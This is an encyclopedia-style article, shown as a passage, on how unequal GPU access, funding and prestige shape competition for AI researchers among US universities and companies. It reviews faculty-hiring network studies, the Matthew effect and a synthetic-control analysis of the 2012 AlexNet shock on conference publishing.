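# Competition for AI researchers between well-resourced universities and other institutions, and its effects on research output

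## What AI research requires and how universities differ

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) requires trained people, computing power and money, and universities have these in very unequal amounts. A few own several hundred advanced chips and bring in tens of millions of dollars a year for computing research. Many others have neither, and the large technology companies have far more computing power than any university. Universities compete with one another and with companies for professors and students. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists disagree about how much this competition changes who produces the results. Most of the causal evidence comes from the United States and covers only years before 2020.

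### The research group

Most academic AI research happens in groups made up of one professor and the junior researchers they supervise. The professor (the "principal investigator" on a grant application) sets the direction, raises the money and is responsible for the results. PhD students do most of the daily work. They read earlier papers, write code, run experiments and draft the text. People who finished a US computer science doctorate in 2024 had spent a median of 5.6 years in the programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Postdocs, who have a PhD and work on short contracts, do similar work with less supervision.

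In the United States, a PhD student's stipend and tuition usually come from the professor's grant, from the department in return for teaching, or from a fellowship. Grants also pay most postdocs. In *Economics of Science*, the economist Paula Stephan (2012) estimated that staffing a small lab of eight researchers costs more than $400,000. She also observed professors replacing students with postdocs, who work longer hours and cost the grant no tuition. Many of her examples come from biology, and AI groups rely more on students. The supply of students has started to shrink, with the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments that grant PhDs, recording 15% fewer new computer science doctoral students in 2025.

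To raise money for research, a professor must first find a suitable programme, assemble a team, draw up budgets and data plans, and write a proposal, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). The National Science Foundation, a US government funder, accepted 19% of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26%. At universities with a well-staffed grants office, the office does much of the application work, while professors elsewhere do it themselves between classes.

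A project typically starts with a student trying an idea, such as a change in how a model learns, in an experiment that runs in a day or two. If the idea seems to work, the group runs larger experiments, compares the results with the best existing methods, and removes parts of the new method one at a time to see which of them matter (an "ablation"). It then submits a paper to a conference. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) explain in *The De-democratization of AI* that conferences are the main place where computer science researchers set the field's direction, and that conference papers weigh heavily in tenure decisions. Anonymous reviewers accept or reject each submission, and they often want more experiments. *Position* (2026), an essay calling for machine learning to judge papers by their ideas, objects that large experiments and long lists of ablations have become a default requirement that only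 well-resourced labs can easily meet.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The median accepted paper had five authors and used four chips. A few projects used far more, which raised the mean to 46. In a survey of first authors, the median project lasted about four months. Only about 15% of the papers listed their funders; of those, 85% had government money and 29% had company money.

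### What the chips do

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Manufacturers designed them for video games, and they are good at performing thousands of simple calculations at the same time. That suits AI because a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model works through its data. Researchers call the processing power this takes "compute". Ahmed and Wahed write that before 2012, most researchers used the same general-purpose processors and competed mainly on their ideas. In 2012 AlexNet, a University of Toronto model trained on GPUs, surprised the field by winning an image-recognition contest, and access to specialised hardware began to matter.

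A research group's GPUs limit the size of the models it can train and the number of training runs it can do. A model has to fit in the GPUs' memory, and each run occupies them for hours, days or weeks, during which they can do little else. One run is seldom enough to establish a result, because training starts from random numbers and the outcome varies with them.

Suppose that groups A and B have the same idea on the same day for training language models better, and both want to test it on a model with one billion parameters. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, calculated from short test runs that such a model takes 18 days to train on four A100s, data-centre GPUs that then cost about $19,000 each. Suppose also that a convincing test takes ten runs, five with the new idea and five without. Group A has four of these GPUs, so it does the runs one after another and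 finishes in 180 days. Group B has 64, so it does all ten runs at once, on four GPUs each, and can drop the idea after 18 days if it is bad. By the time A finishes its test, B could have done ten rounds of up to sixteen runs each, correcting its mistakes between rounds.

Group A can instead run the test on a smaller model. A model with 160 million parameters takes three days on the same four GPUs, so ten runs take a month. However, a reviewer may question whether the result holds for larger models.

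Four GPUs is a realistic figure for group A. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four for days at a time, and that 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud company. The example is generous to A because it assumes the chips are always free, whereas one respondent reported waits of two to three days and another said waits grew much longer before deadlines. The sample was small and recruited through word of mouth and social media, but an earlier, larger survey found a similar shortage. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reported that 62% of 229 language-processing researchers had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people, some of them in companies, had access to 86% of the total.

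Published papers are a poor guide to how many GPUs research uses. Hao and colleagues found that only about one paper in six gave the number. Where they could compare a paper with its first author's own account, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, partly for experiments left out of the final version. Any study that relies on published GPU counts will therefore miss some of the GPUs used.

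### How far apart universities are

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes how academics get access to GPUs through machines in their own lab, a campus cluster where jobs wait in a queue, national facilities, or a company that employs their students as interns or joins a project. Campus clusters vary widely in size. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) lists purchases of 384 H100s, then Nvidia's best chip, at Harvard, 300 at Princeton, and 600 at the University of Texas at Austin. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only four gaming-grade GPUs in a desktop computer. Many researchers share the big university clusters, so the gap per person is smaller than the totals suggest. By comparison, Meta announced an order for 350,000 H100s in the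 same week that Princeton announced its 300.

Research spending is similarly uneven. Among 57 US computing departments that Allen and Taufer track through the Taulbee survey, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while the bottom quarter hardly changed. They also found that the median university in R1, the highest US category of research activity, spent $14.9 million on computing research, compared with $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to build research capacity. Department size explains part of such differences. The seven largest departments in the Computing Research Association's data, each with at least 75 professors, have a median of $25.4 million in outside research money, or at most about $340,000 per professor at that median. The Taulbee survey excludes colleges that teach mainly undergraduates, and nobody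 has good trend data on them.

### From inputs to output

Economists of science describe research in the way they describe a factory, with a production function that relates what goes in to what comes out. Ahmed and Wahed use this version:

*output = f(knowledge, skills, materials, equipment, effort)*

In AI, knowledge means what earlier work has established, and many of the skills can be learned only by training models. Materials are mainly datasets, equipment is GPUs, and effort is the hours researchers work. Under the assumptions of this model of research, more of any one input raises output when the others are held fixed. An institution can also borrow an input, as a university does when it works with a company that has GPUs.

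The formula does not specify the shape of *f*, and most of the disagreement is about that shape. If inputs can replace one another, a clever group can make up for missing chips. If they work only in combination, a professor without chips gains little from an extra student, and a cluster without students goes unused. Stephan, whose version has four inputs (knowledge, time, materials and equipment), conceded that economists know considerably less about the actual function than about how useful the concept is. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) treats funding and time as the two inputs that matter most to professors, and infers how productive professors believe they are from what they would give up for each.

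Four views of the gap between universities stress different parts of the function. The first stresses equipment. Ahmed and Wahed argue that deep learning, the kind of AI that runs on GPUs, made an essential input so expensive that most universities fell behind. In the second view, effort matters most, and elite universities lead because they can pay more postdocs and graduate students to do research. The third stresses knowledge and skills, which universities lose when professors and new PhDs go to companies. Supporters of the fourth view doubt that the equipment gap does as much harm as people fear, since extra computing power may add little to a paper's influence. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) takes this position. The four views can overlap. For example, a professor who leaves for a company because the university has too few GPUs is evidence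 for both the first and the third.

### Cumulative advantage

The same universities have the most inputs decade after decade. The usual explanation is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources that make later success more likely. A production function does not explain this persistence because it describes only one period.

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the idea of the Matthew effect in his 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science*. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named the effect after the Gospel verse that begins "For unto every one that hath shall be given". Strictly, the Matthew effect concerns recognition, but Merton treated the flow of resources to institutions as a version of it. Centres with a record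 of excellence receive far more research money, and their prestige attracts a disproportionate share of the promising graduate students. As a result, Merton wrote, "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". Because the loss is relative, a university can improve every year and still fall further behind.

Merton reported that six US universities trained 22% of PhDs in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. These figures are consistent with his theory but don't prove it, because the six may have admitted the most able students, or prize committees may have favoured people from famous universities.

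Twenty years later, Merton added in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* that gaps widen only until "countervailing processes" dampen them, a qualification that people often leave out. Cheap technology can be one such process. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) followed 3,771 US life scientists as their universities joined BITNET, an early email network, and adopted internet domain names. Scientists at middling and lower-ranked institutions published more and found more new co-authors, though those at the top gained in the quality of their work. Unlike email, GPUs are expensive and one person's job keeps another's waiting, so there is less reason to expect them to narrow the gap.

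Allen and Taufer describe a feedback loop in AI grant funding, in which proposal staff and protected time help professors win awards that pay for more of both. They propose investigating this loop and do not claim to have measured it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes an equivalent loop in companies, where better models attract customers whose payments buy the next round of chips.

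### Measuring output

Whether universities or companies appear to produce more AI research can depend on how researchers measure output. Academics wrote 4,851 of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected, and company researchers wrote 1,425. But companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, while universities produced none, according to Allen and Taufer. Notable models are those that the research group Epoch AI judges important enough to list. In 2023, by Stanford HAI's count, companies produced 51 notable models and universities produced 15.

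Paper counts are easy to make, but they give a minor variation the same weight as a discovery. They also depend on which institutions get the credit. Ahmed and Wahed credit a paper to every category of institution with at least one author on it, so a joint paper by Google and MIT counts once for companies and once for elite universities. Hao and colleagues credit only the senior author's institution, so their shares of papers can't be compared with Ahmed and Wahed's.

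Citations come closer to measuring influence, since they record other researchers' use of a paper, but reputation also affects them. Merton recounts that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two papers from one joint project back to back, alternating the order of their names. The paper that listed Lewontin first, who was better known, collected about 525 citations, while the other collected about 310.

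Awards recognize exceptional work but miss most other work because their number is fixed. Merton called this the problem of the forty-first chair, after the French Academy, which had forty seats and never admitted Descartes or Molière. Lists of notable models leave out theory, datasets, evaluation methods and any technique that companies build into their own systems, so a professor whose idea was used in twenty company models would get no credit for it.

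Researchers also define "elite" differently. Ahmed and Wahed use it for the top 50 of the 2018 QS World University Rankings, and call places 201 to 300 "mid-tier" and 301 to 500 "lower-tier". QS ranks whole universities worldwide, so an excellent computer science department in a middling university falls in a low band. Ding and colleagues separate the top 25 US research institutions from a middle tier and from everything outside the top 50, so their middle tier ranks far above Ahmed and Wahed's. Others rank universities by research spending, or by prestige in faculty hiring, which they compute from where each university's PhD graduates become professors. Two studies can therefore both find that elite universities are pulling ahead while counting largely different universities as elite.

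## How the best-resourced universities attract faculty and students

Universities compete with each other for students choosing a PhD programme, new researchers looking for a first faculty job, and professors with offers from elsewhere. A rich university can usually offer more money, more computing power and a better-known name. There are good data on PhD admissions and on where professors trained, but very little on later careers.

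### PhD admission

Most US departments decide on PhD applications once a year. Professors look for students they would want to supervise, and the department offers as many places as it expects to be able to fund for the next five or six years. Computing departments in the United States and Canada received 47,267 applications in 2025 and made 5,955 offers, or about one for every eight applications, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. Most people apply to several places. Only 3,140 new students enrolled, so nearly half of the offers did not lead to enrollment. Some of the people who turned down offers took jobs or changed their plans, but many must have gone to another department, though nobody publishes data on which departments lose students to which.

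Applicants with several offers compare supervisors, the universities' reputations, access to GPUs and how secure the funding is. A student paid from a professor's grant may have to change projects when the grant ends, whereas a fellowship funded by the university's endowment continues. Chiasson (2026), in *Harvard Privately Weighs $500 Million Fundraising Push for Scientific Research*, reported that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which covers far more than AI, ran a successful campaign in spring 2026 to raise $100 million for endowed PhD fellowships. At a typical payout of about 5%, an endowment of that size yields about $5 million a year indefinitely. Few universities have donors who could give that much.

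### The first faculty job

To fill a post, a department advertises it, reads candidates' papers and reference letters, and invites a few candidates to give a talk and meet the faculty. It then makes an offer to its first choice. A candidate with two offers can use each to negotiate better terms on the other.

Computing departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and filled 303, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. When departments explained why posts at any level had stayed empty, 46% of their answers were that candidates had turned down their offers, and only 21% were that they had found nobody suitable. Departments are evidently competing for many of the same people. Fewer new assistant professors now come straight from a PhD. Among those whose previous position was known, 38% came from a postdoc, 34% from another university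 and 17% directly from a doctorate.

Researchers assess which universities do best in this market by looking at where professors did their PhDs. The best-known study, published by Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore in 2015, covers more than 16,000 professors of computer science, business and history at universities in the United States and Canada. In a magazine article about the results, Clauset (2015) reported that 18 universities had trained half of the computer science professors.

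The study also ranks universities by prestige, using only hiring data. It looks for the order in which the fewest professors have moved up, meaning that they work at a university ranked above the one that trained them. Suppose university A has placed ten graduates as professors at B and twelve at C, B has placed six at C, and C has placed one at B. B ranks above C because only one of the 29 professors has moved up if the order is A, B, C, compared with six if it is A, C, B. With real data, many orders tie for the fewest upward moves, and a university's prestige rank is its average position across those orders.

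*Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) uses the computer science part of these data, which covers 205 departments. Only 12% of the professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. Although the prestige ranking uses no opinion surveys, research funding or citations, it is close to the one *U.S. News & World Report* publishes (r² = 0.80).

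A later study is much larger. Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, followed 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors in all fields at 368 US universities from 2011 to 2020. They computed prestige with an algorithm called SpringRank, which gives each university *i* a score *s*ᵢ and chooses the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

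*Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)²*

Here *Aᵢⱼ* is the number of professors with a PhD from university *i* and a job at university *j*. The formula treats each hire as evidence that *i* stands one step above *j*. Because it squares the distance from that one step, a move from the bottom of the ranking to the top affects the scores more than a small upward move, whereas the earlier method counts both the same.

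Wapman and colleagues found that 80% of US-trained professors earned their doctorates at 20.4% of the universities. Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford alone trained 13.8% of them. In mathematics and computing, 13% of professors worked at a higher-ranked university than the one where they earned their PhD, compared with 21% in medicine and health. Across all fields, the typical professor worked at a university below the one that trained them, by 18% of the length of the ranking.

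Some of this would happen even if prestige did not matter, because a university that trains more people will place more of them. To account for this, Wapman and colleagues randomly shuffled the hires a thousand times without changing how many professors each university trained or employed. The real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones in 94 of 107 fields. The imbalance also grew after hiring, because professors from universities that train few faculty left the profession at nearly twice the annual rate of the others.

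Neither study separates AI from the rest of computing, and neither covers hiring after 2020. A new AI department could have a different pattern.

### Talent or reputation

These figures have two obvious explanations. The most prestigious universities may admit the most able students and train them well, in which case hiring committees are simply picking the best candidates. Or committees may prefer graduates of famous universities to equally good candidates from elsewhere.

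Way and colleagues tried to separate the effects of ability and prestige on hiring. They modelled how each year's computer science candidates were matched to that year's jobs, and tested which characteristics best predicted who went where. Publications and the difference in prestige between the candidate's university and the hiring university both mattered. If committees cared only about ability, and publications measured it perfectly, prestige would not have improved the predictions. But Way and colleagues counted papers, adjusting for subfield, and did not measure their quality. Committees read the papers and hear candidates speak, so some of the apparent preference for prestige may be a preference for quality that the study did not measure.

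Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore found that departments prefer candidates with prestigious doctorates beyond what differences in productivity explain. The political scientist Henry Farrell emphasised this finding in *Academia is not a meritocracy*, a commentary on their study. Clauset offers the plausible explanation that a department has to guess how productive someone will be over forty years from a few years' work, so a PhD from a famous university looks like the safe choice. Hiring from such a university also lets a less famous one show applicants that it attracts good people.

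Jim Herbsleb's career suggests that a record of good work can make up for a PhD from a less prestigious university. Herbsleb had a PhD from the University of Nebraska, which ranked 128th for prestige, and offered to work for free at the University of Michigan until a postdoc position opened. That postdoc led to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, which ranked seventh. Herbsleb told Clauset that the hard part was getting the chance to build a record.

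There is better evidence of a reputation effect in peer review. Wapman and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that reviewers accept more papers from prestigious institutions when they can see who wrote them. Hiring committees always see which university a candidate comes from, so reputation could affect their decisions too. Universities that rank high in one field also tend to rank high in unrelated ones, which is hard to explain by each department's talent alone, but a university's wealth could explain this as easily as its reputation.

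Reputation could also sustain itself. Lee, Clauset and Larremore (2021), in *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks*, simulated several rules for choosing new professors. The rule that best reproduced the real inequality was a very simple form of cumulative advantage, in which a university's chance of supplying the next hire at any university was proportional to the number of hires it had already supplied. Under the rules that fit the data, universities hardly ever changed rank. The simulation shows that this feedback can produce a stable hierarchy by itself, but it doesn't establish that the real hierarchy arose this way.

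The pattern almost certainly reflects both selection and reputation, but nobody knows how much each contributes. It is also a poor guide to any one person's prospects. In *Forecasting faculty placement from patterns in coauthorship networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out that researchers have rarely checked whether such correlations predict what happens to new candidates.

Highly ranked departments have an advantage in choosing candidates. Way and colleagues found that these departments recruited women at higher rates than their model predicted, and that this appeared to hold back lower-ranked departments trying to do the same. When many departments want the same small group of candidates, each hire leaves fewer for the others.

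### Moving and staying

Once a professor has a good record, other universities may try to hire them. The professor can take a written offer to their own dean, who may respond with a retention offer, such as a raise, fewer courses to teach, more lab money or a named chair. Counts of faculty moves leave out professors who stay after such a negotiation, although the competition has changed what their university spends.

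Moves between universities are fairly uncommon. Wapman and colleagues found that 6.9% of professors in all fields changed universities between 2011 and 2020. According to the Computing Research Association, computing departments reported losing 267 faculty members in 2025. Of these, 105 retired, and about five times as many moved to another academic post (101) as to a non-academic job (20).

The association does not publish where the 101 people went, so its figures can't show whether richer universities are taking professors from poorer ones. Nobody has published how many AI professors move between universities, which direction they move in, or how many stay because of a retention offer. Claims that elite universities are stripping other departments of AI faculty therefore rest on individual cases.

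Judging from salaries, a university seems to have to pay 5% to 7% extra to hire a senior professor who already has a good job. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* reports that newly hired full professors earned a median of $214,008 in 2025, compared with $203,943 for all full professors. For associate professors, the figures were $160,100 and $149,014. New assistant professors earned slightly less than existing ones. But there were only 57 senior hires in the data, and the departments that can afford to hire senior people may pay everyone more.

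Senior posts are also harder to fill. Departments failed to fill 20 of 46 associate professorships, a far higher proportion than for assistant professors. Some candidates may have used their offers to negotiate better terms with their current employers, which would help explain the difference, but the numbers are small and the survey has no data on this.

### What universities offer

Private universities pay more than public ones at every level. The median private computer science department pays assistant professors $147,000 and full professors $230,000, compared with $129,000 and $201,000 at the median public department. These are nine-month salaries, and many professors pay themselves for part of the summer from grants. The salary gap between R1 universities and R2 universities, the next category, is 13% for assistant professors and 33% for full professors. An R2 university can therefore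 come fairly close to an R1 salary for a new assistant professor, but would struggle to keep the same person twenty years later. Private departments also pay postdocs more, a median of $76,000 compared with about $65,000 at public ones, which helps their professors recruit.

Universities give new professors start-up money to spend on research before their first grants arrive. It can pay for students, a postdoc, equipment and travel. The Computing Research Association's salary tables don't include it, and there are no comparable public figures for AI. A rough estimate for one postdoc and four A100 GPUs is $209,000, excluding benefits and any PhD students. The postdoc costs $133,000 over two years at the 2025 median salary of $66,504. The GPUs cost $76,000 at the 2024 price of $19,000 each, and provide only as much computing power as a typical academic had that year.

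Universities can also offer faculty more time for research. New professors at research universities often teach one course a term or less at first, while professors at teaching colleges may teach three or four. A professor who spends most of the week on classes can't supervise many experiments. Lighter loads cost the university money because somebody else has to teach the courses. There are no good figures on teaching loads in AI.

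Access to good students may be the hardest part of an offer for a rival to match. A less famous university can raise a salary within weeks, but it can't quickly change where the strongest applicants want to study. A professor therefore has reason to accept a lower salary to work with those students, who in turn want to work with well-known professors.

### GPU clusters

A university that owns many GPUs can offer a new professor access to them instead of money to buy a few. The professor can run larger experiments and rely on engineers to keep the machines running. The university can reassign the GPUs if the professor leaves.

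Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has one of the largest academic computing clusters in the United States. The institute opened in 2022 with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. After an expansion announced in March 2026, it has 1,144 GPUs: 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 192 RTX PRO 6000s and 144 A100s.

Harvard may now buy about as many GPUs again. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) first reported the plan on 5 October. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the Kempner Institute, and a second, anonymous source told the newspaper that about $25 million was under discussion but that the number was not final. The university declined to comment on the number. At that price, a cluster the size of Kempner's would cost about $22,000 per GPU. Sabatini expects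 the new GPUs to be open to the whole university, whereas Kempner gives priority to its own affiliates.

| University | Computing resource | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard (private) | 1,144 GPUs at the Kempner Institute | 2026 | The Harvard Crimson |
| Texas at Austin (public) | 600 H100s | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Princeton (private) | 300 H100s | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Massachusetts (public) | Share of a centre with five other universities | Funding to 2030 | MGHPCC |

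Harvard, the richest university, had fewer H100s than Texas in 2024. Texas and Princeton may have bought more since the dates of these figures. The University of Massachusetts has joined Harvard, MIT, Yale, Boston University and Northeastern in the shared centre. The six universities are matching an initial state investment and expect total funding to pass $120 million by 2030. Sharing gives a public university access to machines that it might not be able to buy alone, but its richer neighbours can use them too.

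Other universities have announced investments without saying how many GPUs they have. In January, Fisher and Hill (2026) told MIT professors in *New research computing services available* that the university would keep offering everyone a base level of GPU access and would charge less than commercial prices for longer, larger jobs. Franklin (2026) reports in *CMU, Pitt embrace AI as region debates data centers* that Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh are also expanding in AI, and that their plans include a new supercomputing data centre.

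The Harvard Crimson reported that Kempner's standard limits are 16 GPUs at a time per user and 96 per account, which several people may share. Even within those limits, its researchers have a big advantage. The ten-run test of a one-billion-parameter model that takes 180 days on four A100s would take one Kempner user 54 days, even if the chips were no faster, because they could do four runs at once. A group with access to 40 GPUs through a shared account could do all ten runs at once and finish in 18 days.

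The running costs are large too. A Yale task force, citing a senior Harvard professor, wrote in 2024 that $150 million of the Kempner gift was for computing over 15 years. Sabatini said the $150 million included engineers' salaries. That is $10 million a year, about two-thirds of what the median R1 university spends on all its computing research.

It is uncertain whether GPU clusters attract researchers. Someone who trains large models would probably prefer a university with GPUs, and Sabatini called demand for them at Harvard "essentially infinite". But nobody has compared changes in faculty hiring or PhD acceptances at universities that built clusters with changes at similar universities that didn't. Universities that buy GPUs are often also hiring more AI professors and raising more money, so simply comparing universities with and without clusters would overstate the GPUs' effect.

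### Funding cuts, visas and recruitment abroad

Since the start of 2025, US federal agencies have ended existing grants and slowed new ones. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, link these changes to a fall in PhD admissions. They work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for leading research universities and wants more federal funding. Across all subjects, 55 of its member universities together admitted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, the second large fall in a row. Some now let a department admit a student only if it already has the money to fund them. Miller and Smith write that some universities have paused doctoral admissions entirely and turned away strong applicants in fields including AI, but they give no separate figures for AI.

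In 2025, computing had a shortage of places or visas, not of applicants. According to the Computing Research Association, international applications to a fixed group of departments rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and domestic applications rose by 44%. Yet the number of new computer science doctoral students fell in 2025. Demand may have weakened since then. Miller and Smith report that international applications across all subjects fell by 21% for autumn 2026, although domestic applications rose by 3%.

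Funding cuts will probably favour universities that can replace lost grants with their own money. When the government froze Harvard's grants, the university set aside $250 million from its central budget to keep research going (Patel and Yoon, 2025, *With Grants Frozen, Harvard Allocates $250 Million From Central Budget*). In autumn 2026 it announced another $150 million, of which $100 million would go to its schools in proportion to their federal funding (Chiasson, 2026, *Garber Announces $150 Million for Harvard Research Amid Federal Funding Uncertainty*). A university without large reserves would have to cut students or staff.

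However, rich universities also have the most federal money to lose. The 55 universities that cut admissions by 15% are among the strongest in the country, and there are no comparable figures for poorer ones, so it is too early to say that elite universities are gaining a larger share of PhD students. Those that can still pay for places have more domestic applicants to choose from, though.

Visa limits are a problem for almost every US computing department, because at least 64% of new computer science doctoral students in 2025 were not US or Canadian residents, depending on where they enrolled. The clearest evidence that visas reduced enrolment comes from physics. *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025* (APS News, 2026) reported, based on an American Institute of Physics survey of departments, that visa problems and uncertain funding had both contributed to a fall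 in first-year students. If the same is true in AI, universities in other countries will benefit most.

According to Miller and Smith, those universities are trying harder to recruit international students, and their governments are writing policies to attract researchers whom the United States is driving away. Miller and Smith don't say how many AI researchers have accepted offers. A recruitment drive favours universities with public money and timely visas, and it could help those that normally would rarely beat Harvard or Stanford in recruiting.

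For now, US departments have plenty of new PhDs to hire. Computer science doctorates, which reflect enrollment from years earlier, reached a record in 2025. Departments in the Taulbee survey expect to employ 11.5% more assistant professors in the following year, after a fall in 2025. But the Computing Research Association expects the smaller intake of students to reduce the number of new PhDs in the early 2030s. Departments will then be competing for fewer people unless they cut their hiring plans or hire more from abroad.

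## The view that the cost of computing has pushed most universities out

Ahmed and Wahed argue that most universities can't afford the GPUs that deep learning requires. Neil Thompson, an MIT research scientist whose work supports this argument, told MIT Sloan that academics were getting priced out. There is strong evidence that universities have almost stopped building the largest models. It is less certain how much lower-ranked universities' presence at conferences declined, or whether a lack of GPUs was the reason.

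### How rising costs could exclude universities

Until about 2012, the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as ordinary computers improved. Then it began to grow much faster. Ahmed and Wahed use an OpenAI estimate that it doubled every 3.4 months, while *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) cites a later estimate of six months. Even at the slower rate, computing power grows about a thousandfold in five years, compared with less than sixfold when it doubles every two years. Better chips provided only part of the extra computing power, and the cost of training some widely used models reached tens of millions of dollars.

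A larger training run often improves results without any new idea, so a group with a good new method and four GPUs may get worse results than a group with an old method and four hundred GPUs.

Even universities with money for GPUs can find it difficult to train large models. Researchers have to split the model or its data across many GPUs, which is hard to program, and chips fail during long runs. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies employ engineers to handle these problems, whereas PhD students usually work alone or in small teams.

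Ahmed and Wahed therefore predicted that companies and elite universities would produce more AI research after 2012 and that other universities would produce less. They also expected elite universities to benefit from partnerships with companies, because the companies had GPUs and data and the universities had the scientists. Earlier studies had found that lower-ranked universities were catching up in economics and the life sciences. If they were falling behind in AI, the cause would have to be specific to AI.

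### The 2012 natural experiment

To test the prediction, Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences. Ten of the conferences, including NeurIPS (machine learning) and CVPR (computer vision), cover AI. The other 47 cover subjects such as algorithms, mobile computing and software engineering.

Ahmed and Wahed's study relies on AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Because few people had expected it, universities and companies are unlikely to have arranged their research in advance to benefit from it. Measuring its effect requires an estimate of who would have published at AI conferences without it. The changes at other conferences can provide that estimate only if the two kinds of conference were following parallel trends before 2012, and Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm that they were.

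They used the generalized synthetic control method instead, which makes a separate projection for each AI conference. It rests on this equation:

*Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜθᵢₜ + xᵢₜ′β + λᵢ′fₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ*

*Yᵢₜ* is the number of papers that one group, such as the top 50 universities, published at conference *i* in year *t*. *δᵢₜ* is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise, and *θᵢₜ* is the effect of the ImageNet surprise. *xᵢₜ* is the total number of papers at the conference, and *β* is how many more papers the group normally has there for each extra paper in that total. *αᵢ* covers lasting differences between conferences, *ηₜ* covers changes that affect all conferences in a given year, and *εᵢₜ* is random variation.

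The remaining term, *λᵢ′fₜ*, accounts for hidden trends that a simple comparison can't. *fₜ* stands for trends that many conferences share, such as a growing interest in research among companies, and *λᵢ* is how strongly each trend affects conference *i*. The method estimates the trends from the 47 non-AI conferences. It then uses the years before 2012 to estimate how strongly the trends affected each AI conference, and projects what would have happened there if AlexNet had never won. If the projection for one conference in 2016 is 200 papers from top-50 universities, and those universities actually published 240, the effect for that conference and year is 40 papers. The final estimate is the average effect across the ten AI conferences and the years from 2012 to 2019.

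The table shows the results in papers per AI conference per year. In the first column, a paper counts fully for every group with at least one author on it. In the second, a paper's authors split the credit.

| Group | Full credit to each group | Credit split among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
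| Ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The university rankings are from QS, and the companies are the technology companies in the Fortune Global 500. One sentence of the paper gives a loss of 8 for universities ranked 201 to 300, but the introduction and results table both give 14.

The effect for the large technology companies was small until 2014 but reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019, a steep rise that the averages obscure. Smaller technology companies such as Nvidia and Baidu also gained, while large companies outside technology did not. The method detected no measurable effect on historically Black colleges and universities, which together had published only 260 papers at the AI conferences in twenty years, so their output had little room to fall.

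Companies' joint papers with universities rose by 41 per conference, while papers by companies alone rose by only 8. Of the additional joint papers, 26 included a top-50 university and 4 included one ranked 301 to 500. Joint work with companies may therefore account for around two-thirds of the elite universities' gain of 40 papers. This suggests that elite universities got ahead partly by using companies' GPUs instead of buying their own. But some of these papers may count as joint only because one author was a professor with a second job at a company.

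### How far to trust the estimates

To check their results, Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis as if the surprise had come in 2009, and the method correctly found no effect before 2012. They also treated two software engineering conferences as if they were AI conferences, and again found no effect. These tests make it less likely that the method finds effects that don't exist. But the published versions of both tests use papers by technology companies, so they give less support to the estimates for universities.

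The results depend somewhat on the ranking used. A university could have risen in the 2018 QS ranking because it did well in AI, so Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis with the 2011 ranking and got nearly the same results. With the *U.S. News* global ranking, the gain for the top 50 fell to 19 papers, and the loss for universities ranked 301 to 500 was no longer statistically significant. The loss of about 14 papers for those ranked 201 to 300 appeared with all three rankings.

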